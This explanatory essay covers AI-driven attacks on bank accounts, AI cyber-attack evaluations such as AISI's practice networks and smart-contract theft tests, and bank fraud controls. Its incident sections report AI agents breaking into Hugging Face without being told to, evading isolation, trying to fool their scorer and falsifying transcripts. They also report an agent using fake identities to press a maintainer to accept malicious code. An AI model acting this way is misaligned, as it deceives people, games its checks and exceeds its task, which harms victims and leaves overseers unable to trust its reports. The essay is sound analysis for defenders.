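# AI-driven attacks on bank accounts, and the logging, rollback and trading-halt rules that guard against them

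## Bank money as records, and the claim that an attack on it can be undone

An AI-driven attack on bank accounts is an attempt to steal or destroy the money in them, in which an AI system does much of the work. Bank money consists of records on computers, so an attacker can reach it from anywhere, by sending the bank a false instruction or by tampering with the records directly. Several sets of rules help guard against such attacks. Banks must log transactions, keep backups for restoring their systems, and refund customers after some thefts. Exchanges must pause trading when prices fall too fast. Many people conclude that because bank money is only records, and the records have backups, banks could simply undo an attack.

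### What a bank balance is

When someone has 10,000 in a bank account, her bank owes her that amount rather than storing notes that belong to her. *Money in the modern economy*, a Bank of England primer (McLeay, Radia and Thomas, 2014), describes a deposit as an IOU from a commercial bank to its customer. Such deposits made up 97% of the money the British public held in December 2013. Each is an asset for the customer and an equal debt for the bank.

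The bank records these debts in its ledger, the authoritative record of what it owes each customer and what each customer owes it. Banks also create most money by writing in their ledgers. The Bank of England's *How is money created?* explains that when a bank lends £100, it credits the borrower's account with money that did not exist before. That money disappears when the borrower repays the loan.

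A ledger entry is separate from the debt it records. If somebody wiped a customer's balance from the ledger, the bank would still owe her the same amount, but she and the bank would have lost their means of showing how much.

### From an instruction to settlement

Paying someone at the same bank takes two entries. In the example that opens *A simple explanation of how money moves around the banking system* (2013), Alice owes Bob £10 and both bank with Barclays. After the payment, Barclays owes Alice £10 less and Bob £10 more, and no money has entered or left the bank.

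If Bob banks elsewhere, Barclays can lower Alice's balance but cannot change the other bank's ledger. The other bank has no reason to owe Bob another £10 until it gets £10 from Barclays. Settlement is the transfer that discharges what one bank owes another for a payment. Medieval merchant houses settled at fairs, largely by cancelling debts against each other, as McLeay and colleagues recount. Modern banks mostly settle using reserves, the balances they hold in accounts at the central bank. The *Payments Report 2026* from the Riksbank, Sweden's central bank, describes this as the normal route, with exceptions such as card payments. Banks can also settle through correspondent accounts, which they hold with one another, though *Payment Systems* from Banka Slovenije, Slovenia's central bank, describes this as less common.

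The Reserve Bank of New Zealand divides an electronic payment into steps. The payer instructs her bank, and the bank authorises the payment, which in this description means checking that funds are available. The bank then sets up the transaction with the payee's bank (clearing), and the payment settles. Banks separately use passwords, codes and similar checks to verify that the instruction came from the customer. The funds check alone would not stop an attacker's payment if the account held enough money.

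All of this can happen at any hour and without delay. The Riksbank's *How payments work* describes how Sweden's RIX-INST service settles instant payments between banks in real time, around the clock, all year. After a certain legal point, a settled payment has finality, which means nobody can revoke or unwind it.

A payment between two banks that settles in reserves changes the ledgers of the payer's bank, the payee's bank and the central bank. Each commercial bank can rewrite only its own ledger.

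### Ana's five minutes

Suppose Ana has 10,000 at North Bank. A thief controls an empty account at South Bank, where Ana's landlord also has an empty account. Every payment settles immediately in reserves. At 10:00 a false instruction in Ana's name sends 6,000 to the thief's account. At 10:03 Ana, who has noticed nothing, pays her landlord 500 in rent. At 10:05 the thief moves 5,000 to a third bank.

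| Time | North owes Ana | South owes the thief | South owes the landlord | Change in North's reserves | Change in South's reserves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 10:00 | 10,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10:00 | 4,000 | 6,000 | 0 | −6,000 | +6,000 |
| 10:03 | 3,500 | 6,000 | 500 | −6,500 | +6,500 |
| 10:05 | 3,500 | 1,000 | 500 | −6,500 | +1,500 |

The books balance on every line. By 10:05 North owes Ana 6,500 less than it did and has 6,500 less in reserves; South owes 1,500 more and has 1,500 more. Each entry correctly records a payment that took place. The fault lies outside the ledgers: Ana never consented to the first payment, which makes it an unauthorised payment. (Had a caller talked her into sending the 6,000 herself, it would be authorised push payment fraud, and the law may well treat her differently.)

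Ana should have 9,500, her original balance minus the rent. Her balance in North Bank's ledger was never 9,500 that morning, so nobody can find the figure by looking up an old balance. To calculate it, someone has to know which of the two payments Ana made herself.

### AI agents

The sender at 10:00 could be a person with a stolen password or an AI agent, which is an AI model connected to tools so that it can carry out a task of many steps with little human direction. In *Intelligent financial system*, a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues (2024) write that such a system combines a language model with the ability to plan, long-term memory, and usually access to outside tools that let it run code, use the internet or trade. An agent with a browser and a login can therefore make a bank transfer, whereas a chatbot can only explain how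 to make one.

In June 2024, when that paper came out, prototypes existed mainly in programming. In *Scoop*, a report for the news site Axios, Mills (2026) wrote that by October 2026 large American banks were finding agents inside their customers' accounts. In most cases the customer had given the agent a username and password so that it could run errands, which most banks' rules forbid. But some agents had contacted call centres or seemed to act independently of their users' instructions, and one bank executive admitted to having trouble telling an agent that a customer had let in from one that had got in by itself. Mills relies largely on unnamed sources. A Morgan Stanley spokesperson told Axios that the bank had seen no "rogue AI agents" on its platforms, though it has begun blocking third-party agents.

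Banks built their fraud and identity checks for people, as panellists warned in American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*. An agent using the customer's own credentials is not clearly either the customer or an intruder. Some firms are accommodating agents. The broker Robinhood offers them accounts with a separate sum of money, limits and a kill switch, but leaves the risk with the customer. Mills reports that most banks have authorised, or are moving towards, read-only access, which lets an agent view an account but not act on it.

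### Four things an attack can change

Attacks on bank money differ in what they change, and so in what anyone would have to do to undo them.

Some attackers send false instructions through a customer's account without touching the bank's own systems, as happened to Ana. This is an ordinary and common crime. PYMNTS's *The Next Bank Run May Start With an AI Hack* reports that unauthorised-party fraud, driven by stolen credentials and account takeovers, accounted for 71% of fraud incidents in the United States in 2025, up from 48% the year before.

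False instructions can also come from inside the bank. An attacker who breaks into staff systems can issue payments with the bank's own authority, without needing a customer's password. The standard example is the 2016 theft from Bangladesh's central bank through SWIFT, the network banks use to send each other payment messages. Fintech Brainfood's *Poor AML will ruin stablecoins*, which is mainly about stolen cryptocurrency, cites the theft as a reminder that conventional finance has the same problem.

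An integrity attack alters or destroys the records themselves, and nobody need receive any money from it. Suppose that at 10:00 an intruder had instead changed Ana's balance from 10,000 to 4,000, or scrambled the balances of every customer at North Bank. No reserves would have moved, and South Bank's ledger would have no record of the attack. Integrity attacks differ from data theft, in which the intruder copies the records without changing them, and from attacks that only lock the bank out of its systems.

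Lastly, an attacker can disturb market prices. If Ana keeps her savings in shares, an attacker can hurt her without changing any record of what she owns, by using false news or orders from hijacked trading accounts to drive the price down. Trading programs can contribute to such a fall even without an attacker. Aldasoro and colleagues link even early, rule-based computer trading to cascades and herding in the American stock market crash of 1987.

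Press coverage tends to sort attacks by size instead. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic began a tightly restricted release of Mythos, a model that it said could cripple parts of the internet, including major financial institutions. The US Treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve called in the heads of Wall Street to discuss it. Axios' *AI's threat to your money*, reporting on that meeting, distinguished large-scale attacks on financial infrastructure from small frauds that drain single accounts, and called the large-scale attacks the bigger threat. Automation blurs this distinction, because ten thousand thefts like Ana's in one morning would together be a large attack. The Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas writes of "automated bulk account takeovers" and of fraud that reaches economies of scale within hours.

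### The reassuring claim

Toby Walsh, a professor of AI at UNSW Sydney, responded to Mythos with a fair case for calm in *Why banks are so worried the latest AI models will rob them*, from April 2026. He took the danger to banks seriously, pointing to their decades-old systems and arguing that defence is much harder than attack, but he told their customers, "You personally don't need to be too worried." In Australia, a government-backed scheme insures the first A$250,000 of a customer's deposits, and the securities regulator makes sure that banks investigate fraudulent transactions and reimburse customers who were not at fault. Walsh thought it was probably unwise to withdraw the cash and keep it under the mattress.

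Walsh claims only that somebody will reimburse the customer, which could be true even if the thief keeps everything. The popular version goes further and says that the banks would simply change the entries back. Patrick McKenzie, who works in payments, gives better grounds for this view than most people who hold it. In *Finality does not exist in payments*, he argues that truly final transactions mostly do not exist, and that a professional can think of finality as a probability that depends on the technology and the organisations behind the payment.

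People often use "rollback" for all of this, so the word covers several legal duties: to keep logs, to be able to restore systems, to try to recall a payment, and to refund a customer. A bank can meet one of these duties and fail another. Strictly, rollback returns a ledger or database to an earlier correct state. Reversal returns money already sent, through a new payment or a cancellation. Reimbursement covers the customer's loss with someone else's funds, whether or not anyone recovers the money. In Ana's case, rollback would reset North Bank's ledger to its state before 10:00, reversal would recover money from South Bank or from wherever the 5,000 went, and reimbursement would have North credit her with 6,000 at its own expense.

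At full strength, the claim that an attack can be undone draws on all three remedies and on pauses in trading as well. It needs seven premises:

1. Banks can spot false instructions. They use transaction monitoring, the automated scoring of payments, to hold or refuse suspicious ones. American banks may also pool customer and transaction data, which, the Dallas Fed says, enables them to freeze accounts or stop fraudulent transactions in real time. North Bank would have to pick out the 6,000 and let the rent through.
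2. Banks record every change. North would have an audit trail, a protected, time-ordered record from which it could reconstruct what happened at 10:00 and at 10:03.
3. Banks can rebuild damaged ledgers. If an intruder had scrambled North's balances, the bank would restore a clean copy and put the morning's genuine payments back in.
4. Banks can bring back money already sent, both the 1,000 still at South Bank and the 5,000 that has left it.
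5. Any loss that remains falls on those able to bear it, such as a bank or an insurer, and not on Ana.
6. Exchanges can pause markets. Their circuit breakers, rules that halt trading when prices move beyond a set limit, would give people time to find out whether a fall has a real cause.
7. All of this works fast enough when attackers hit many banks at once. Banks are at least preparing for bad days: Mills reports "day after" planning meant to let them quickly secure or restore customers' access.

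No single attack requires all seven. To repay Ana, North has to recognise the theft and then either recover the money or shift the loss away from her, so a weakness in one of those two remedies matters less if the other is sound. Protection against an integrity attack depends on the audit trail and the rebuilding of the ledger, and against an attack on prices it depends mainly on the trading halt. Walsh's advice relies almost entirely on the loss falling on somebody who can pay. But a bank that owes refunds only to customers who were not at fault must first establish what happened, which requires intact records.

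## What AI-driven attackers have been shown to do

The thief who took 6,000 from Ana could have relied on AI a little or a lot. In an assisted attack, AI does one part of the job, such as imitating a voice, and the thief does the rest. In a delegated attack, the thief picks the target, gives an agent a goal and perhaps approves a few decisions, while the agent carries out most of the steps. In an unsanctioned attack, there is no thief, and an agent working on some other task breaks into a system that nobody told it to attack.

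Attacks that official reports call "fully automated" are usually not the unsanctioned kind. The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which monitors threats to the EU's financial system as a whole, uses the phrase in *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026) to mean that agents can carry out an attack in a pipeline without human intervention. It adds that this does not make the entire chain of steps autonomous. Someone still has to assemble the pipeline and direct it at a bank.

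### Tests on practice networks

Most of the measurements come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models. Its tests measure what an agent can do on its own once a tester has given it a goal. *A Mythos moment?* (Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues, 2026), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, describes two of these tests.

One test is a set of 95 narrow tasks at four levels of difficulty. Each task requires the model to find a flaw that testers have planted in a system and use it to retrieve a hidden token. On the expert level, Anthropic's Mythos Preview succeeded 68.6% of the time. GPT-5.5, which the AI company OpenAI released a few weeks later, scored 71.4%. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the next-best models in the comparison scored 52.4% and 48.6%. AISI's first report on Mythos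 had put it at 73%, so GPT-5.5's small lead means little. The improvement over time is more important, since AISI found that no model could complete any expert task before April 2025.

The other test, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, from a first look around to complete takeover. The ESRB gives an estimate of 20 hours for a human operator to complete it. Each model gets ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens (the small units of text a model reads and writes). Models from late 2025 completed about a third of the steps on average. By May 2026, as AISI reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a newer version of Mythos Preview had taken over the whole network in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

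Aldasoro and colleagues also estimate that one attempt at such an attack, using 100 million tokens, costs $5,000–$10,000 on Mythos Preview, about a fifth of that on other leading models such as GPT-5.5, and as little as $50–$100 on cheap models such as Grok or DeepSeek. An attacker also has to pay for failed attempts. If every attempt uses all 100 million tokens, the success rates above imply a cost per takeover of roughly $8,000–$17,000 with Mythos and $3,300–$6,700 with GPT-5.5, which is cheaper even though it succeeds less often. The $50–$100 figure is harder to use because Aldasoro and colleagues do not give the cheap models' success rates on this network.

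Banks have good reason to care whether the cheap models can catch up, because many of them are open-weight, so anyone can download them and run them where the developer cannot monitor them. In AISI's internal evaluations, open-weight models trailed the best ones by 6 to 10 months in 2025, and AISI has since found a narrower gap. It cautioned that these results did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the jumps that Mythos and GPT-5.5 had made.

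AISI also tracks the length of tasks that a model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it revised the figure to 4.7 months. Mythos and GPT-5.5 then far exceeded both trends and came close to the limit of what the test can measure, since its longest task takes an expert 12 hours. Only six of the tasks take eight hours or more, so the exact rate of growth is uncertain, but the length is clearly increasing.

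The Last Ones is an easy target, though. The attacker starts inside a small network that nobody defends, and setting off alarms has no consequences. Success there shows that a model can carry out dozens of connected steps over a long period, but it is weak evidence that a model could get past a bank's security team.

### Zero Energy

AISI therefore built a harder target, Zero Energy, which imitates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research and follows many recommended security practices. It took five months to design, build and secure, with help from the security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed its design. AISI did not deliberately leave a way in. On 1 December 2026, AISI announced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that two OpenAI models had taken over the network without human help.

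| Practice network | Model | Successful attempts | Cost in model use |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview (newer version) | 6 of 10 | $5,000–$10,000 per attempt |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | about a fifth of that |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | $429 (median) |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | $168 (median) |

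GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." The July estimates of attack costs are already out of date, because GPT-6.2 Astra's median takeover of a hardened network cost about a thirtieth of the lowest estimate for one Mythos attempt at a weak one.

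The models also formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges. AISI thinks the results support OpenAI's view that both models have reached its "Critical" level for cyber capability. OODA Loop explains that a model gets this rating if it can by itself develop working attacks on unknown flaws in many hardened real systems, or if it can plan and execute a whole attack on a tough target given only a high-level goal.

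*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists many caveats from AISI that bear on how far these results apply to a bank. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, so an ordinary OpenAI customer could not expect the same results. Some of the Windows protections were off, and the systems lacked recent updates. A mistake in the network's setup also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended.

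For banks, the biggest gap in the test is probably that no person or AI system responded to alerts from the automated protection on Zero Energy's computers. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run lasted 15.4 hours, and a bank with a competent security team would probably notice an intruder in that time. A five-hour intrusion overnight would be easier to miss.

Other differences made Zero Energy harder to attack than a real company. It had no real users to deceive and none of the old systems that accumulate in large organisations, whereas banks have many of both. Zorz adds that AISI thinks better software around the model, a bigger budget or a human steering it could improve the results.

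The models also had a narrow goal, which was to gain administrative control over one part of the network. To take any money, a thief with that control at North Bank would still have to reach the systems that send payments or hold the ledger, which banks usually guard separately, and then get a change past the bank's own checks. AISI's results show that the early part of such an attack has become cheap, but they don't cover these later steps.

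### Simulated thefts of cryptocurrency

Researchers have tested AI-driven theft itself in cryptocurrency, where thieves face far fewer obstacles than at a bank. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that holds funds and pays them out according to its own code. Anthropic explained when it introduced its SCONE-bench test in December 2025 that a flaw in a smart contract can allow direct theft, so researchers can simulate an attack and count the proceeds in dollars.

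SCONE-bench consists of 405 real smart contracts that attackers exploited between 2020 and 2025. Ten AI models together reproduced 207 of those thefts, for $550.1 million in simulated losses, according to Particle.news' *Anthropic Study Shows AI Agents Can Autonomously Execute Lucrative Smart-Contract Exploits*. That total may overstate the models' abilities, because they may have read about the older thefts in training. The researchers therefore looked separately at 34 contracts that attackers had exploited after March 2025. CyberInsider reports that the models reproduced 19 of these thefts, worth $4.6 million.

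The agents then searched 2,849 new contracts with no known flaws and found two flaws. The Decoder's *Anthropic study shows leading AI models racking up millions* reports that GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, took $3,694 in simulated funds and cost $3,476 to run, a profit of only about $218. The costs of AI attacks have fallen since, and Anthropic reported in 2026 that Mythos Preview outperformed every other model it tested on an updated version of the test.

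No real money moved in this work, but the results show that AI can turn a software flaw into money when the software alone decides who gets paid. At a bank, the money still has to reach an account after the software approves the payment. Ana's 6,000 had to arrive in an account at South Bank, a second institution that could in principle freeze it.

### Criminals with AI help

Outside the laboratory, the best-documented thefts involving AI relied on imitation. In early 2024, an employee at the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, joined a video call with fake versions of the company's chief financial officer and other colleagues. The employee sent about HK$200 million (US$25 million) in 15 transfers, according to the Hong Kong police. In 2019, the head of a British energy company sent about €220,000 after a phone call from someone who sounded like his boss at the parent company.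 The company's insurer believed the fraudsters had used voice-imitation software.

The fraudsters in these thefts used AI only for the disguise. They chose the victims, wrote the story and arranged accounts to receive the money themselves. They deceived a bank's customer rather than attacking a bank, and the banks carried out instructions from someone authorised to give them. This is authorised push payment fraud against a company instead of a private person, and better security inside the bank's own network would not have prevented it.

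More recently, India's cyber security agency, CERT-In, warned that AI-assisted attacks on financial firms had abused trusted business workflows to trigger unauthorised payments, as reported in The Hacker News' *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms* (2026). These attacks are similar to the attack from inside a bank described earlier. "AI-assisted" could cover anything from using AI to translate an email to an agent carrying out nearly the whole attack, so the warning is better evidence of what was attacked than of what the AI did.

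### Attacks that agents mostly ran

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to spy on about thirty organisations. The targets included financial institutions, technology companies, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic estimated that the AI had done 80–90% of the work, with people intervening at a few decision points. Only a few of the attempted break-ins succeeded, and Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained credentials that did not work. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), by the consultancy Booz Allen, calls this the first large-scale espionage campaign "conducted almost entirely by AI". Booz Allen sells cyber security services, so it has some interest in the threat looking large. The spies wanted information, and Anthropic did not report that they had moved any money.

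Anthropic could estimate the AI's share because the attackers used its own service, where it could see what they had asked Claude to do. Investigators rarely have this advantage. When attackers run an open-weight model on their own machines, no developer has a record of the conversation, and the victim sees only the incoming traffic.

The bank hacks that South Korea disclosed in autumn 2026 hit at least seven financial institutions, including Hana Bank, KB Kookmin Bank and Shinhan Bank, and exposed the personal data of at least 68,000 people. Smalley (2026), in *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks*, reports that officials suspect a Chinese cyber security tool called Artex AI. President Lee Jae Myung said only that "signs have emerged" of AI agents in at least some of the attacks. Smalley calls this the first known example of AI agents hacking the financial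 sector, although a year earlier Anthropic had listed financial institutions among the targets of spies who used AI.

Banks were clearly the victims in this case, but the intruders copied records, including customers' names, incomes and borrowing histories, and the reports do not describe changed balances. CyberCartel, a gang that used Claude and Grok agents to automate attacks in Latin America, also stole data without any reported change to balances. It took passwords and other details from more than 400 institutions, including banks and payment apps, according to Tom's Hardware's *CyberCartel hacking gang used Claude and Grok AI agents to automate attacks*. Stolen passwords can later lead to thefts like Ana's.

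The wider crime figures lagged behind the tests for some time. In September 2026, Martin wrote that software makers had been issuing security fixes at record rates but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks (*AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, 2026). On 24 November, the NCSC announced that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, 2026). Artex was the tool attracting the most attention.

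According to the NCSC, the attackers exploited no new weaknesses and used tools that gave them only what a typical criminal could already get, but their attacks had become faster, cheaper and more persistent. This threat is much less exotic than a model inventing its own techniques in Zero Energy, and a bank that keeps its systems updated is fairly well defended against it. Assuming that criminals will stay so far behind the laboratories would be rash, because the cost of attacks by the best models has fallen so quickly.

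Attack counts do not show how many attacks involve AI. Aldasoro and colleagues cite global figures in which reported data breaches jumped in 2025 and automated ones became more common, but an automated breach may use only a simple script. They warn that such data are more informative about the type of incident than about the tools behind it, "not least because attackers do not self-report".

### Agents that nobody told to attack

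In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models. Nobody had asked them to. OpenAI was testing how well its agents could exploit software flaws, and had accidentally given many of them impossible tasks. Two staff members of the research organisation METR and a colleague from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating, and published the results in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

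Roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them later joined the attack on Hugging Face. Earlier accounts had described only one or two agents, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it into passing them. Stealing the answers seemed to be a lesser aim, and they were not after money.

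The AI did essentially the whole attack, and the target was not a bank. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* identifies the main driver as an internal research prototype that OpenAI had never intended to release, so the incident should not be taken as an example of what criminals can do today. The investigators were also missing data on a small part of the agents' activity, and they had so much data on the rest that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

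One METR finding bears directly on the claim that a bank could reconstruct an attack from its records. The agents put considerable effort into falsifying the transcripts of their work, without being instructed to, because they wrongly expected the scorer to read them. About 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained some successful falsification, all of it on a small scale. An agent's transcript is easier to corrupt than a bank's audit trail should be, because the transcript records what the agent itself typed and received.

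AISI had a smaller incident of its own in the same month. It ran a hacking challenge 122 times with several models, and in 10 of those runs an agent took action against real people and organisations on the internet. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It used fake identities it had created to press the project's maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5, and identifies no resulting harm.

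The attempt to deceive a person is the worrying part for banks, because their call centre and payment staff deal with strangers all day. No one had told the agent to deceive anyone. But AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off safeguards, and in some runs a faulty prompt implied that the challenge had no legitimate solution. AISI was also unsure to what extent the agent thought its targets were part of the exercise.

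Martin reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems during security evaluations that summer, in most cases by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials. In the two incidents that investigators have described in detail, however, someone had instructed the agents to hack, so these incidents are poor evidence of how often an agent given an ordinary task, such as paying a bill, would break into something along the way. *US banks have detected unvetted AI agents accessing customer bank accounts* (Hale, 2026) covers agents found inside customers' accounts, but customers had let most of them in, so these cases do not settle the question either.

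### Has an AI agent ever altered a bank's ledger?

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public case of an AI-driven integrity attack, in which the attacker falsifies a bank's records. The Indian attacks produced unauthorised payments, and the South Korean intruders copied data. OpenAI's agents did falsify records, but only of their own work. Expecting an integrity attack by AI means extrapolating from the facts that models can take control of networks, that some have tampered with logs, and that a bank's ledger sits on a network.

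The absence of a known case is only mildly reassuring. A bank that found altered balances might have good reasons to keep quiet. It could also easily mistake a subtle change for a software fault or an employee's work. Even if it discovered the intrusion, it might never learn whether an AI agent or a person had made the change.

Another explanation is that most attackers want money. A thief who scrambled North Bank's ledger would earn nothing unless he could extort a ransom for restoring it, whereas a false payment would bring him money within seconds. Aldasoro and colleagues associate organised criminals with ransomware and fraud, and list disruption among the aims of states and state-sponsored groups. An attacker who simply wanted to destroy bank records would more likely be a state or a group it sponsors. Such attackers are also better able to afford the strongest models and have less need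 to profit from an attack.

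## Telling a false payment instruction from a true one

If North Bank had refused to send Ana's 6,000 at 10:00, nobody would have had to recover it. The bank would have had to recognise within seconds that the instruction was false, and then accept her true instruction to pay the rent, which came three minutes later. Banks check whether the login is valid, whether the customer consented, and whether the payment looks normal. A payment can pass any one of these checks and fail the others.

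### Login, consent and pattern

Authentication checks the user's credentials at login. Qasim explains in *Securing digital financial assets from AI-driven fraud, a shared mission* that more financial apps now use multifactor authentication, which requires at least two credentials, such as a password and a passcode sent to the user's phone. This makes a stolen password much less useful by itself, but a valid login still shows only that somebody presented the right credentials.

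In payment law, authorisation means the customer's consent to a payment, not the check on available funds. North Bank cannot observe Ana's consent, so it has to infer it from the login and whatever she confirmed on the screen.

Transaction monitoring scores each payment by comparing it with the account's history and with patterns from known frauds. A high score means the payment resembles past frauds, but the customer may still have agreed to it.

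| Payment from Ana's account | Valid login? | Did Ana consent? | Does it look normal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana pays her usual rent | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ana pays a 6,000 deposit on a new flat | Yes | Yes | No |
| A thief with her credentials sends 6,000 | Yes | No | Probably not |
| A caller tricks Ana into sending 6,000 | Yes | Yes, but under a deception | Probably not |
| Ana's AI agent buys something she never asked for | Yes | Unclear | Probably |

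Every payment in the table has a valid login, so authentication cannot tell them apart. Monitoring would probably flag the theft and the scam, but it would also flag the deposit on the flat. Britain's financial regulator, the FCA, warns banks in its *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024) that even customers with predictable habits sometimes make unusual payments, and that many people have erratic accounts for good reasons. The FCA therefore treats an unusual payment as grounds for further enquiry, which may or may not find anything suspicious.

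### Why most alerts are false

Suppose a bank handles 10 million payments, of which 1,000 are fraudulent, and its monitoring flags 90% of the fraudulent payments and 0.1% of the honest ones. These numbers are invented, and a system this accurate would be very good.

The system catches 900 frauds and misses 100. It also flags 0.1% of the 9,999,000 honest payments, which comes to 9,999. Only about 8% of its 10,899 alerts are correct, because honest payments outnumber fraudulent ones by nearly 10,000 to one. For half of the alerts to be correct, the bank would have to flag no more than about one honest payment in 11,000, without missing any more fraud.

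Reviewing these alerts at ten minutes each would take staff about 1,800 hours. The bank could instead reject every flagged payment automatically, but it would reject eleven honest payments for each fraud it stopped.

Suppose attackers automate their work and fraud rises tenfold. Suppose also that the new frauds look less like the old ones, so detection falls from 90% to 70%.

| | Ordinary times | Ten times the fraud, 90% detection | Ten times the fraud, 70% detection |
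|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent payments | 1,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Frauds flagged | 900 | 9,000 | 7,000 |
| Frauds missed | 100 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Honest payments flagged | 9,999 | 9,990 | 9,990 |
| Share of alerts that are true | 8% | 47% | 41% |

Missed frauds rise from 100 to 3,000 because attacks increase tenfold and weaker detection triples the share that the bank misses. To keep missed frauds at 100, the bank would have to raise its detection rate to 99%.

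Meanwhile, the share of alerts that are correct rises from 8% to 41%. A manager who judged the system by that share would think it had improved a great deal, even though thirty times as many thefts got through over the same period.

The bank could lower its threshold, which would catch some of the frauds it misses. But if that meant flagging 1% of honest payments, it would produce about 100,000 false alerts.

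The tenfold rise is an assumption, and the crime figures so far show a much smaller increase. According to FBI figures that Qasim cites, American cybercrime losses in 2025 were just over $20 billion, 26% more than in 2024. Victims attributed $893 million of losses to AI-driven scams, less than 5% of the total. Qasim thinks this is probably an underestimate, because it includes only cases in which the victim noticed the AI and reported it.

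Under-reporting also makes it hard for a bank to fill in this table for itself. The bank can count false alerts because it investigates them, but it learns of a missed fraud mainly when a victim complains. A bank that thinks it misses 10% of frauds may therefore be missing far more. The US Federal Trade Commission received reports of about $12 billion in fraud losses for 2024 but estimated that the real cost could have been as high as $195.9 billion, according to American Banker's *Banks can share fraud data in real time, Fincen says*.

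### Ten seconds to decide

European banks have already had trouble with false alerts when screening payments for sanctions. They used to compare the payer and payee of each transfer with lists of people whose assets the EU had frozen. According to the preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/886* (2024), banks flagged a very large number of transfers, and the large majority of the flags were wrong. An instant payment in euros has to arrive within ten seconds, so banks had no time to check the flagged payments and rejected them.

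The EU responded by ending this screening of individual instant payments. Banks now compare their whole customer list with the sanctions lists at least once a day. This works because sanctions apply to customers, whom a bank can check overnight. Fraud mostly depends on the individual payment, so to stop it a bank has to monitor payments in the seconds before the money leaves.

The same regulation also protects payers by requiring a check on the payee's name. The check applies to all credit transfers in euros, including slower ones, and banks in the euro area have had to offer it free since October 2025. When a customer enters a name and an account number, her bank asks the payee's bank whether they match. If they don't, her bank must warn her that the money may go to someone else. If they nearly match, her bank shows her the real account name. This happens before she can authorise the payment.

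The check gives no score, so it avoids the trade-off between missed frauds and false alarms, although a misspelt name can still cause a needless warning. It should help a customer who has been talked into paying "her landlord" at an account in a stranger's name. It would not have helped Ana at 10:00, because the warning goes to whoever gives the instruction, and that was the thief. The regulation also forbids banks from using the check to stop the payer going ahead. Business customers who submit many payments as a package can opt out of the check.

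Customers can also ask for a cap on their instant payments, per day or per payment. A cap of 1,000 would have blocked the transfer of 6,000 even if nobody had recognised it as fraud. But customers must be able to change their cap at any time, so its protection depends on how well the bank checks who is changing it.

### Time to ask the customer

HM Treasury's *Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024*, which took effect that October, let British banks delay a payment if they have reasonable grounds to suspect that someone other than the payer has used fraud or dishonesty to bring it about. The payment must be in sterling and within the UK, and the payee must not have initiated it, which excludes most card purchases. The bank has until the end of the next business day to establish its grounds and tell the payer about the delay. It must carry out or refuse the payment by the end of the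 fourth business day.

The delay is meant to let the bank contact the payer, the police or the other bank, and the bank may not simply wait out the four days. The FCA takes "reasonable grounds" to mean more than speculation but less than knowledge, with some objective facts behind it. A high score from a monitoring system can help establish such grounds, but the bank should also consider the circumstances of the particular payment.

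The power covers only payments that the customer authorised. Parliament and the regulators were thinking of authorised push payment fraud, so it fits the case where Ana believed a caller better than the case where a thief stole her credentials. North Bank might not know which had happened until it phoned her, and in both cases the call would save her money.

Delaying a payment is also optional. When the FCA consulted on its guidance, many firms objected to its list of warning signs, partly because they feared it would push them into delaying every payment that matched. The FCA removed the list. Some firms also pointed out that a victim who trusts a fraudster may send the money through another bank if the first one refuses. The FCA replied that a bank is free to try to talk the customer out of paying.

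On the invented figures above, a bank that delayed every flagged payment would hold up eleven honest customers for each fraud. Some of those customers would be buying a house or paying a tax bill. The bank has to cover interest and charges that the delay directly causes them, but not wider losses such as a missed investment. The FCA expects banks to record how long each delay lasted, why they suspected the payment and whether it went through. A bank could use those records to work out how many honest payments it delays for each fraud, a figure few outsiders have been able to see.

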